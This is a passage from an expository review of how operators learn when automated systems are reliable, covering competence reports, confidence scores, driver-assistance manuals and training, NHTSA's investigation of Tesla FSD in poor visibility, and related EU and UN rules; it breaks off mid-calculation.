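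The study with planted failures used a simplified mission. In about a third of the waves of enemies, the agent stopped attacking and simply walked towards them. The players had spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft II and were used to commercial games, where computer-controlled units rarely fail so badly. After seeing a few failures, some called the agent terrible and were reluctant to use it, although it performed well in the other two-thirds of the waves. Others attributed human motives to it, including one who thought it was scared of big enemies. Players also mistook simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy, for elaborate tactics.

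After playing, participants watched a replay with a timeline of the agent's actions. They could select any action to see which features of the situation had led to it and what would have changed it. An experimenter guided them through the first explanations, asking them to read each one aloud and say what it meant. Druce and colleagues found that clear contrasts between good and bad behaviour, with a consistent explanation of the cause, helped correct false beliefs.

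After this review, players understood better when the agent would fail, and they performed better with it. Playing with the agent before the explanations had not significantly improved their understanding or performance. This is some of the best evidence that teaching can improve both, but its strength is hard to judge because the paper gives neither the number of players nor the size of the gains. The players also had intensive personal instruction about failures whose causes the researchers knew for certain.

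### How much people retain and where they can apply it

The experiments differed in how much people had to remember and in how far the test departed from the lessons.

| Experiment | What people learned | Reminder during the test | Cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting aircraft | One rule with two factors | Reference card | The same combinations of direction and algorithm |
| Wikipedia questions | Nine topics | Their own written rules | New questions, some on two untaught topics |
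| Traffic lights | Ten regions | None, or recommendations on the screen | New photographs |

None of these three experiments varied only the number of conditions, so they don't show how many a person can remember. Two of the experiments allowed reminders, so participants had to rely much less on memory.

The tests also came soon after the lessons. The whole rerouting experiment took about two and a half hours, and the lessons and test on Wikipedia questions took about 20 minutes. Neither experiment measured whether people would remember the conditions after a month.

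Experience may lead an operator to discount a correct warning even if she remembers it. Suppose she learns that the obstacle detector is right in only 80 per cent of foggy scenes, while she is right in 90 per cent. The warning will seem unnecessary in the four out of five foggy scenes where the detector is right. If she updates her estimate for fog with the delta rule at a learning rate of 0.35, two successes in a row raise it from 80 to 92 per cent, and she begins to rely on the detector again. The chance that the detector is right in her first two foggy scenes is 0.8², or 64 per cent. At a learning rate of 0.03, her estimate would pass 90 per cent only after 23 successes in a row, which is very unlikely. Operators may therefore need to hear in advance that the detector will often work in fog, and that a few successes there do not contradict the warning.

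There is little evidence on whether lessons carry over to new conditions. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, when people left a question to the AI, they scored 51 on the nine taught topics and 43 on the two untaught ones, but the untaught topics had too few questions to tell whether the difference was real. People can also extend a lesson too far. From an example about musicians, some concluded that the AI was good at questions about people in general, which would lead them to rely on it for politicians and footballers too.

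## Systems that report their own competence during use

Operators taught through lessons have to remember the conditions under which a system is reliable and recognise them during use. Developers can instead have the system estimate its chance of success in each case and show this competence report to the operator. On a wet evening, the operator of the obstacle detector might see that its current answer has a 62 per cent chance of being right. She could then judge the scene herself, even without knowing that reflections from the road cause the errors.

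### Three kinds of competence report

| Competence report | Example | When the operator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score for one output | The answer "clear" has a 70 per cent chance of being right | With the answer |
| Warning of unfamiliar input | This image is unlike the training images | With the answer |
| Forecast for a whole task | The car has a 90 per cent chance of finishing tonight's route without help | Before departure |

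A confidence score and a warning about unfamiliar input measure different things, so they can disagree. A detector may give a scene in rain at dusk a low confidence score but no warning, because its training data included many such scenes. The first snowfall may trigger a warning even though the detector happens to handle snow well.

A forecast for a whole task must account for what happens after each error, as well as the scores for single outputs. If a detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time and a journey contains 1,000 independent scenes, the chance of a journey without any error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The chance of a safe journey may be much higher, because many errors do no harm.

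A confidence score, like an operator's trust, needs resolution, meaning that it should differ between cases where the system is more and less reliable. A detector that displayed 95.2 per cent for every scene would give the operator no reason to treat one scene differently from another.

### What DARPA asked systems to report

DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which later produced the BAE Systems project on simulated driving. DARPA wanted learning systems to assess their own performance continuously as weather or lighting changed, and to report the results to people in an easily understood form. According to the programme page, DARPA's *CAML*, a system should have information about the abilities it has learned, the conditions in which it learned them, the strategies it uses, and the situations those strategies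 suit. Operators would use this information to choose between machines for a mission and to decide how much freedom to give each one. The programme has since ended.

The announcement gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car distinguishes people from objects with 90 per cent accuracy in these conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second does it with 99 per cent accuracy but has attempted it fewer than 100 times.

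If the second car was right in 98 of 99 attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy starts at about 94.5 per cent. If the first car was right in 900 of 1,000, its interval runs from about 88 to 92 per cent. The second car is therefore the better choice despite its shorter record, provided the earlier nights resembled this one. If it had made only ten attempts, all correct, its interval would start at 69 per cent, and the rider could not be sure that it was the better choice.

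### A forecast with five parts

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed report for systems that plan a series of actions. The report is called factorised machine self-confidence because it splits the assessment into five indicators. In the paper's running example, a self-driving truck has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A supervisor who doesn't know how the software works decides whether to send the truck.

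| Indicator | What it assesses | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the system turned the user's wishes into the right goal | Unclear instructions from the supervisor |
| Model and data validity | Whether its model of the world is accurate enough | A coarser model of how the truck and gang move |
| Solver quality | Whether its method finds a good enough plan | Fewer simulated samples during planning |
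| Outcome assessment | Whether the plan is likely to produce acceptable results | A detour or a tighter deadline |
| Past experience | How it has done on similar tasks | Earlier failures on the same roads |

The outcome assessment works in four steps.

1. The software runs the plan many times in simulation and gives each run a score. In the example, the truck gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each step on the way.
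2. The user sets the lowest acceptable score, for example 0.
3. The software computes G, the average amount by which runs exceed that score, and L, the average amount by which they fall short. A run that falls short adds nothing to G, and a run that exceeds the score adds nothing to L.
4. In its simplest form, the indicator is (G − L)/(G + L), which ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the truck arrives after four steps in 60 per cent of runs, for a score of 600, and the gang catches it after five steps in the rest, for a score of −1,500. Then G is 0.6 × 600 = 360, L is 0.4 × 1,500 = 600, and the indicator is −240/960 = −0.25. The indicator is negative because the losses are large, even though the truck usually arrives, so a supervisor who took it for a probability of success would misread it. A variant that counts only whether each run passes the threshold would give 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

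The single number also does not show whether the risk is a rare large loss or a frequent small one. A score of 0.5 can mean a gain of 10 in 99 per cent of runs and a loss of 330 in the rest, or a gain of 990 in 1 per cent of runs and a loss of about 3 in the rest. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest other versions of the formula and separate scores for different outcomes.

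To assess solver quality, the software compares the scores from the system's plan with those from a reference planner. The best possible plan is usually unknown, so Israelsen and colleagues propose training another model to predict how well planners will do on new tasks. They regard the remaining three indicators as harder to compute and develop detailed methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality.

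This gap matters because the outcome assessment depends on the system's model of the world. Suppose heavy rain disables the roadside sensors that locate the gang, and the model doesn't account for rain. The simulated runs will succeed as often as before, and the supervisor will see the same reassuring number. The indicator for model validity should reveal the problem, but it is one of the three without a detailed method. The system could show the supervisor the five indicators separately or combine them into one score. The paper tests its calculations in simulation and leaves the effect on people to other studies.

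### Confidence scores and people's reliance

The most realistic of the early experiments put pilots in a flight simulator. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 flight instructors an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half learned only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a confidence display that changed during the flight. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

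In the income-guessing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each of the 72 online participants guessed first and then chose between that guess and a model's. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy.

Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. This happened even in groups that had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. Participants without scores relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence, although they had 20 practice cases and feedback throughout. That experience had not given them a usable sense of when the model was reliable.

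The scores still did not improve the participants' final answers. They were right in 65 per cent of cases and the model in 75 per cent. The model did better than they did at every level of confidence, so the best policy was to always follow it.

### When the scores are accurate

Other experiments compared good confidence scores with poor ones. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues had 130 online participants check a classifier's labels on photographs of cats and dogs. Participants had 15 seconds for each page of 15 photographs, about three of which had wrong labels. A green border marked labels with at least 80 per cent confidence, and a yellow border marked the rest. One group checked an ordinary classifier, which assigned high confidence to many of its errors. The other checked a calibrated classifier, whose confidence matched its accuracy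 more closely.

Participants in the calibrated group wrote afterwards that the classifier was accurate when confident more than four times as often as those in the other group. They also wrote more often about using the borders and less often about checking every photograph by hand. One participant kept losing bonus money until he began to accept the green answers and check only the yellow ones. These counts were not tested for significance, but Meyers and colleagues cite companion studies in which the calibrated classifier also led to better performance and faster decisions. Participants had one second per photograph, so they had good reason to use the borders to decide where to focus.

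Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, built a system in which a classifier labels photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, cats and ships, and a display shows whether the classifier needs help. The person has five seconds to decide whether to take over, before seeing the classifier's label. The team's score drops if the person leaves a wrong label in place or takes over when the classifier was right.

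The researchers compared two sources of confidence. One was the usual softmax probability. The other was a separate network that they had trained to output 1 when the classifier was right and 0 when it was wrong. The classifier itself was 80 per cent accurate in both cases. Eight people took part in a first round and eight more in a second, and everyone worked with both versions. The first round gave these averages over 50 photographs:

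| | Softmax confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors the person left in place | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Team's accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust ratings were also 34 per cent higher with the trained self-assessment, and the second round had similar results. Unlike the people guessing incomes, these participants could easily do better than the machine on the pictures it got wrong, so knowing when to step in helped them a lot. However, there were few participants, and all were engineers or scientists at HRL Laboratories, the company that developed the system.

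The system also adapted to each person. In the first round, it issued a request for help when its confidence fell below a threshold that started at 50 per cent. The threshold dropped by five percentage points whenever the person ignored a request and rose by five whenever the person intervened without a request. In the second round, one network estimated the person's trust from the classifier's accuracy, its confidence and the person's responses to its requests. A second network used that estimate to predict whether the person would help.

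Both versions of the classifier used this adjustment, so the comparison does not show whether estimating trust was useful. The first rule could even do harm, because someone who wrongly ignores the system would get fewer warnings. After four ignored requests in a row, the threshold would be 30 per cent, and a photograph classified with 40 per cent confidence would no longer trigger a request.

### Warnings about unfamiliar input

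*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) studied models that diagnose conditions from skin photographs, lung recordings and movement measurements. People who use such models at home may submit poor or irrelevant data. For example, the skin model labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. The researchers measured how far each input was from the training data and converted that distance into a score from 0 to 100. Inputs classed as familiar scored at least 90.

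They then showed 192 online participants made-up diagnoses, with and without this score. A high score raised people's trust in a diagnosis and a low one reduced it, and the scores also affected whether people would base a medical decision on it. The decisions were hypothetical, and the experiment did not test whether they were correct.

The scores were much less dependable for data that resembled the training data. The table shows results for the Mahalanobis distance, with the threshold set so that 95 per cent of ordinary inputs passed.

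| Model and unfamiliar data | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | Unfamiliar data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, another collection of skin images | 92% | 74% | 10% |
| Lungs, recordings from another stethoscope | 79% | 2% | 46% |
| Movement, healthy people imitating Parkinson's disease | 82% | 27% | 98% |

In the second row, 54 per cent of the recordings passed as familiar, so they would have scored at least 90. The model was right on only 2.1 per cent of all the recordings, so even if every correct diagnosis was among those that passed, fewer than 4 per cent of the high-scoring diagnoses were right. The distance worked almost perfectly on photographs of faces or ordinary objects, but a person could have recognised those as unsuitable without help.

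### Whether reports can replace a learned model

If a system can report its competence in each case, operators may not need to learn its performance function. They would not have to remember a list of conditions or recognise when one applies. After an update, they would not have to unlearn the old version's weaknesses, as long as the new version also reported its competence accurately.

A system's report can also depend on distinctions that people cannot see. Suppose the detector's score in rain at dusk correctly drops from 98 to 62 per cent on roads that reflect lamps. An operator who is right 90 per cent of the time follows the detector whenever its score is higher than that. She does as well as an operator who has learned to recognise the reflections, even if she cannot see them. Her team's accuracy is 0.8 points higher than if she knew only about rain at dusk.

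The main objection is that the report has conditions of its own in which it is reliable. Developers fit the score to data they already have, so a distribution shift can make the detector and its score fail together. Suppose it snows, and the score stays at 98 per cent while the detector is right only 60 per cent of the time. An operator who follows the score is then right in 60 per cent of snowy scenes. One who knows that nobody has tested the detector in snow judges these scenes herself and, if snow doesn't affect her, gets 90 per cent. If s is the share of snowy scenes, the score costs more than it gains when

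30s > 0.8(1 − s), so s > 2.6 per cent.

Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially for complex systems in new situations. They recommend combining self-assessment with training that teaches people what to expect from the machine and its self-assessments. An operator would still need a mental model, but a smaller one that covers the conditions in which the self-assessments fail.

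Reports can also come too late. A score for a camera image is available only after the camera has taken the image, so it can't help a manager decide where to install the detector or how many people should supervise it. To choose between two sites, the manager needs to know how the detector performs in the weather at each. A forecast for a whole task comes early enough to help a supervisor choose a route, but it requires a description of the task and a model of the conditions along the way.

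Reading and interpreting a score for every prediction also takes attention. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone with a good mental model of the system might not have to do this. They did not measure whether their participants had formed such a model, but they suspect that scores alone may not be enough to build one, because people would have to work out from repeated experience when the system is reliable.

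Park and colleagues have some evidence that people can do this. After seeing the scores for one kind of data, participants looked at five new examples and picked those that should get a high score. The overlap between their choices and the correct ones averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sound and 0.64 for movement, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because someone who picked all five examples would score 0.6 if three of them were correct.

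### Reasons instead of a map of errors

Dorsch and Moll argue that knowing a system's error boundary is not the main thing people need. They point out that drivers trust their cars without knowing the technical conditions in which the engine would fail to start. They also think a theory centred on error boundaries cannot explain why confidence scores affect trust, because a score doesn't reveal what causes the errors.

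Their alternative starts with two hikers who disagree about which way to go at a fork in a mountain path. One knows the terrain and the other knows the navigation equipment. Before changing her mind, the first hiker would want to hear the other's reasons, how his advice would change if the facts were different, and how confident he is. Dorsch and Moll conclude that a decision aid should likewise supply reasons, counterfactuals and confidence.

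Dorsch and Moll support this with experiments by other researchers. Le and colleagues (2022) showed people how a model's confidence would change if one fact about a case changed, for example if a married person were divorced. This made people more accurate and more willing to follow the model. Ma and colleagues (2023) found that people relied too much on confidence scores when they saw only the scores, but not when they made their own prediction first. The form of the reasons also matters. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, nine people saw bar charts of how much each fact had contributed to the model's answer, and the charts did not make their reliance more selective. Dorsch and Moll think this is because people without technical training find it hard to turn such charts into reasons.

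The comparison with a car is weaker than it looks because a driver notices at once when the engine doesn't start, while an operator may not notice that a detector has missed an obstacle. Dorsch and Moll also judge explanations mainly by how trustworthy the explanations make a system appear, but an explanation can raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. They accept that their approach works only where the confidence scores are reliable and people can understand the grounds for a prediction, so it does not solve the problem of distribution shift.

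Counterfactuals also restore some of the information about how performance varies with conditions. A display might show that the detector's confidence is 90 per cent on this road and would be 40 per cent if the road were wet. The second figure indicates how the detector would perform on a wet road, and an operator who remembers it can use it before the next rain.

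## Driver assistance and its stated conditions of use

Most operators in the experiments so far got a lesson, a live score or regular feedback, whereas drivers usually get a manual. Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Drivers don't have to pass a test on the system's weaknesses before they switch it on. Cars are the largest trial outside the laboratory of whether operators know when a system is reliable. Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, had 1.74 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

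Tesla's published safety figures are averages. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD on. Teslas driven manually with automatic emergency braking and similar features active had one per 2.1 million miles. The FSD figure measures the driver and the system together, since drivers correct some of the system's errors.

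The published average is also a poor guide to reliability in bad weather. Suppose that 1 per cent of the miles driven with FSD are in poor visibility, and that collisions are 20 times as frequent in those miles as in the rest. If the overall average is one collision in 5.4 million miles, the rate in poor visibility would be one in about 320,000. Both assumptions are invented, but they are consistent with the published average.

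### What one manual lists

For the Model S, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists ten kinds of situation in which a driver may have to intervene. It also lists low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog as conditions that can significantly degrade performance. A driver can use one of these warnings only if she recognises the situation before the system makes a mistake.

| Entry in the manual | How a driver could recognise it |
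|---|---|
| Construction zones, sharp curves, merges, multi-lane turns | Signs, the map or the road usually show it several seconds ahead |
| Rain, snow, fog, low light | She can see it, but it may set in gradually, and Tesla gives no level at which to take over |
| Direct sun | She can see it, but it may blind a camera without bothering her eyes |
| Debris, objects sticking out from vehicles | She has to spot the object herself, which is part of the system's task |
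| Another car changing lanes at the same moment | She has little warning, because it depends on what another driver does next |

At 56 miles per hour a car covers 25 metres a second. Debris that becomes visible at 75 metres leaves the driver three seconds to notice it, realise that the car isn't reacting, and brake. Some conditions depend on the camera's position. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, in the Cybertruck manual, lists tunnels and highway dividers that interfere with a camera's view. The driver can see the divider but not how much of the camera's image it blocks.

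Other entries are too broad to guide anyone. "Interactions with pedestrians, bicyclists, and other road users" covers almost every minute of city driving. A driver who treated every entry as a reason for distrust would distrust the system nearly everywhere in town, so her trust would have hardly any resolution there. Tesla gives no error rates, describes the list as only a fraction of the possible scenarios, and warns that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions appear normal. In the edition for the Netherlands, Tesla adds that drivers should not take the absence of a warning from the attention-monitoring system as permission to stop watching the road. The manual gives drivers a sound general rule, to pay attention at all times, but it does not give them a performance function.

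### How descriptions shape a driver's mental model

Much of the research on drivers' mental models concerns adaptive cruise control (ACC), an older aid that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems gave three matched groups, 51 people in all, different descriptions of the same ACC. One covered all its potential failures, one left them out, and one added problems that never occurred. The participants then drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks.

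Experience corrected most of the differences. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation from the same line of work, concludes that incomplete and incorrect mental models became more realistic as people used the system. The idealised description raised trust only at first, and unexpected failures then steadily lowered it. The more effort people needed to correct their mental model, the less they trusted and accepted the system. A manufacturer that hides the limits of its system may therefore lose trust it could have kept. But overall trust can fall without drivers learning where the system fails. For example, failures on a few roads could lead a driver to distrust ACC on every road.

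Experience corrects a driver's understanding of a system only in the conditions the driver meets. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato and colleagues had 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) drive a test car ten times. Trust and acceptance levelled off after about the fifth drive, but drivers tended to forget limits they had not experienced. Drivers may most need a description of these limits, because they have no experience of them.

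The memory model of Lebiere and colleagues gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. In the model, a single memory of age t counts in proportion to t^(−d), and d is commonly set to 0.5. At that value, a fog warning that a driver heard in June would count for about a twelfth as much after 150 days, in November, as it did after one day. A reminder in October, 30 days before that November date, would raise this only to about a quarter.

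AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) reports that owners may understand driving assistance better after six months of use but still know less than a comparison group, partly because that group had received a brief, intensive hands-on session. A small group of drivers also overestimated how much they knew.

These gaps can affect what drivers do when a system fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that ACC users' mental models influenced their reactions to a failure, while their trust in the system had no effect. This supports teaching drivers about a system instead of only trying to adjust their general trust in it.

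### Displays that show the limits continuously

A display can remind drivers of a limit as they approach it. ACC suits this approach because some of its limits follow from simple physics. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, tested a system that could brake at no more than 0.28 g, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. If the car ahead slows and then holds its new speed, the braking that ACC needs to avoid a collision is at least

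(difference in speed)² / (2 × distance).

Suppose a driver follows another car at 25 metres per second with a gap of 37.5 metres. If the car ahead slows to 15 metres per second, adaptive cruise control (ACC) must brake at 10²/75 = 1.3 metres per second squared, which is well within its limit. If the car ahead slows to 10 metres per second, the required braking is 15²/75 = 3.0 metres per second squared, which exceeds ACC's limit, so the driver has to brake as well. The two events may look similar to the driver at first.

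Seppelt and Lee's display showed such quantities as a yellow shape on a small screen. The shape moved down as the gap, measured in seconds of travel, shortened. It grew taller as the time to a collision shortened, and wider as the difference in speed increased. Dashed lines marked the limits of ACC's braking. The shape was a triangle like a yield sign when the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away.

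In a driving simulator, 24 people each drove for 20 minutes four times, twice with adaptive cruise control (ACC) available and twice without. Half of the drives had periods of heavy traffic, in which the car ahead sometimes braked harder than ACC could, and half had periods of rain, which interfered with ACC's sensor. In traffic, drivers with the display relied on ACC more appropriately and often switched it off before it reached its limit. When ACC could not brake hard enough, they also braked faster and more consistently, kept a safe distance and had no collisions. Seppelt and Lee conclude that informing drivers continuously may work better than warning them when a crash is imminent.

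Seppelt and Lee's results are less encouraging for conditions such as weather. The shape faded from bright yellow to light grey as rain grew heavier, and it froze when the sensor failed. But the improvements in reliance that they emphasise occurred in traffic, while for rain they emphasise that the display helped people keep a steadier distance when driving without ACC. They note that hard braking by the car ahead is a visible and certain sign that ACC will reach its limit, whereas rain only makes a failure more likely. A driver in the rain therefore has to judge a probability, as the operator of the obstacle detector does at dusk.

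*Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (Teslarati, 2026) describes the first release of FSD version 15, in which Tesla added a more elaborate display. The display generates a realistic view from a virtual camera above the car to show the driver what FSD plans to do, which could help her notice a wrong turn early. But a view of the plan doesn't show the system's limits. The model that steers the car also generates the picture, so a vehicle that the model has missed may be missing from both the plan and the picture. The driver can catch the omission by comparing the screen with the road, but not if fog hides the vehicle from her too.

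### Training on limits or on responsibility

Partial automation has far more limits than the two that Seppelt and Lee displayed. DeGuzman (2023) argues that training drivers on all of them may be impractical because there are too many to learn and remember. In her survey, knowing the limits did not significantly affect trust or the intention to rely on the system among drivers who had experience with driver assistance. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues measured reactions to an actual failure instead of intentions, so their findings do not contradict hers.

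The alternative is to teach drivers what they have to do themselves. DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (advanced driver assistance systems), compared the two approaches in remote training sessions. One set of videos explained the systems' limitations and the other stressed the driver's responsibility. The two groups did not differ in their knowledge of the systems or in how much they intended to rely on them. Both kinds of training lowered trust in scenarios where the systems might not work. Better resolution would produce this drop, but so would greater caution in every scenario.

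*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and colleagues, 2024) compared responsibility training, limitations training and no training in a simulated car that monitored drivers' attention. When nothing on the road gave advance warning of trouble, drivers with responsibility training looked at another task for three seconds or longer less often than either of the other groups. During the events, drivers with limitations training took over more slowly than both other groups.

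The last result complicates the case for teaching drivers a list of conditions. Drivers who had learned the conditions may have compared the scene with them before acting, but the measured delay does not establish its cause. Some of the events also required no action, so a fast takeover was no advantage in them. Responsibility training had extra benefits for events that the lessons had covered, such as drivers looking longer at the signs of trouble, so specific content still helped.

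Like the briefing that made Masalonis's air traffic controllers raise more alarms of both kinds, responsibility training may make people more cautious without making them better at telling conditions apart. That is acceptable if the extra caution does little harm. A driver supervising FSD has to watch the road in every condition anyway, so she loses nothing by watching it in good weather. Someone who is supposed to leave some cases entirely to the system, such as an analyst with too many images to check, would lose much of its benefit by being more cautious.

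Researchers still know little about which aspects of driver training matter, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), which reports two experiments on the content, style and delivery of training. In the first, all 60 participants received the same basic explanation of each driver-assistance feature and its limitations before the researchers varied what else three groups learned. Comparing the groups therefore measures the effect of extra training, but most owners don't receive even the basic explanation.

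### The investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether FSD gives drivers enough warning when poor visibility affects its cameras. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the previous section's terms, this software should produce a competence report.

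NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. It closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026 and began an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes what it had learned, and the agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines what it is still trying to establish.

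| Statement | Its status |
|---|---|
| FSD's software fails to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately | Alleged defect, which NHTSA is investigating |
| In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the condition, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | NHTSA's reading of the incident data |
| A later update might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
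| The drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene | A possibility NHTSA draws from the circumstances |
| Further crashes of this kind may be missing from the count | NHTSA's suspicion, because Tesla described gaps in its data |

NHTSA has not concluded in these documents that FSD has a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in October, reports that the engineering analysis is continuing and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million.

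Nine crashes are also not enough to work out how reliable FSD is in fog or glare, because that requires knowing how far the cars drove in those conditions without crashing. The July letter includes a request for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility. It also includes questions about how far away the hardware can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. The answers could provide part of the performance function that the manual lacks.

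The agency also defines "reduced visibility conditions" by their effect on the system, as conditions that the car cannot clear and that prevent it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition, because the car has wipers and headlights. The definition matches the likely cause of failure more closely than naming a type of weather would, but it makes the condition harder for drivers to recognise, because they would have to know how well the cameras are working.

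The engineering analysis, as NHTSA (2026) describes it, focuses on whether the system detects the deterioration and alerts the driver with enough time to respond. At 25 metres per second, a driver who needs four seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake will travel 100 metres before the car begins to slow. If she can see only 80 metres in fog, an alert that comes when an obstacle appears is too late, so the fog itself has to trigger the alert.

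The form of the alert also matters. According to NHTSA's letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. A silent yellow message may annoy drivers less if most alerts are unnecessary, but a driver looking away from the screen could miss it.

NHTSA is also examining what Tesla tells people outside the car. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public claims and asks whether each is consistent with what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla warns in the manual that the same conditions can significantly degrade performance. These statements do not strictly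 contradict each other, because a system can operate in fog and still be less reliable there. But a driver who reads only the posts could easily form the idealised model that Beggiato and Krems gave one of their groups.

The letter also asks for Tesla's assessment of how well consumers understand what FSD can do in poor visibility, along with any supporting tests. The reply was due by 12 August 2026.

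### Who has to tell the operator

NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect after cars are on the road. Many other countries, including those of the EU, approve vehicles before sale under regulations agreed at the United Nations. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which control steering and speed continuously while the driver remains responsible.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to document the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions under which it can assist as intended. The manufacturer must also give drivers free, clear information about how the system works and what they must do, and may not mislead customers about its capabilities. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and inform her when it detects that it has reached a boundary. It can report only the boundaries it detects, so if it misses glare on its camera,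 it will not inform the driver.

Drivers may not understand the information they are given. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, observe that international rules emphasise technical requirements, while researchers have paid less attention to how users learn their changing roles. Their study examines whether clearer system names and short written reminders of the driver's responsibility help. Such reminders reach people who never open the manual and can appear when the driver switches the system on.

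The main requirements for high-risk AI in the EU's AI Act don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law. For other high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for the specific groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system.

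Under Article 14, the provider must deliver the system so that the people supervising it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These articles come closer to requiring a performance function than the car manual does. But a provider could probably satisfy Article 13 with an overall accuracy figure and a sentence saying that rain may reduce it. Neither article explicitly requires anyone to test whether the supervisor can predict the system's errors, which is the most direct measure of what she has learned. An amending law of July 2026 also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit decisions, and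 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Teaching the limits or refusing to run

A manufacturer can prevent a system from running outside its design domain instead of telling drivers when not to use it. Drivers then don't have to remember the conditions, and they can't ignore them. This is the better option when a map or a clock is enough to tell whether the conditions are met. For example, if a manufacturer intends its system only for motorways, the car can compare its position with a map and keep the system off everywhere else, which would be more effective than any training.

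Fog, glare and dust are harder because the car has to detect them, often with the same cameras that they impair. Suppose a trained driver recognises half of the occasions when visibility is too poor for her system. If the system automatically refused to operate on 80 per cent of those occasions, and she stayed as watchful as before and recognised half of the remaining 20 per cent, only 10 per cent would go unnoticed.

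But she may stop looking for fog once she expects the car to do it. If she then recognises only one in ten of the occasions that the car misses, the unnoticed share is

0.20 × 0.90 = 18 per cent,

which is still much better than the 50 per cent with training alone. With a refusal that catches only 30 per cent, however, it would be

0.70 × 0.90 = 63 per cent,

and she would have been safer without it. In this example the refusal has to catch at least 44 per cent of the occasions to make up for her reduced attention. NHTSA's investigation concerns exactly this kind of detection, so manufacturers can't assume that it works well enough.

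Making the software more sensitive raises the catch rate but also causes more needless refusals. If visibility is too poor in 2 per cent of minutes, and the software flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others, then

(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 73 per cent

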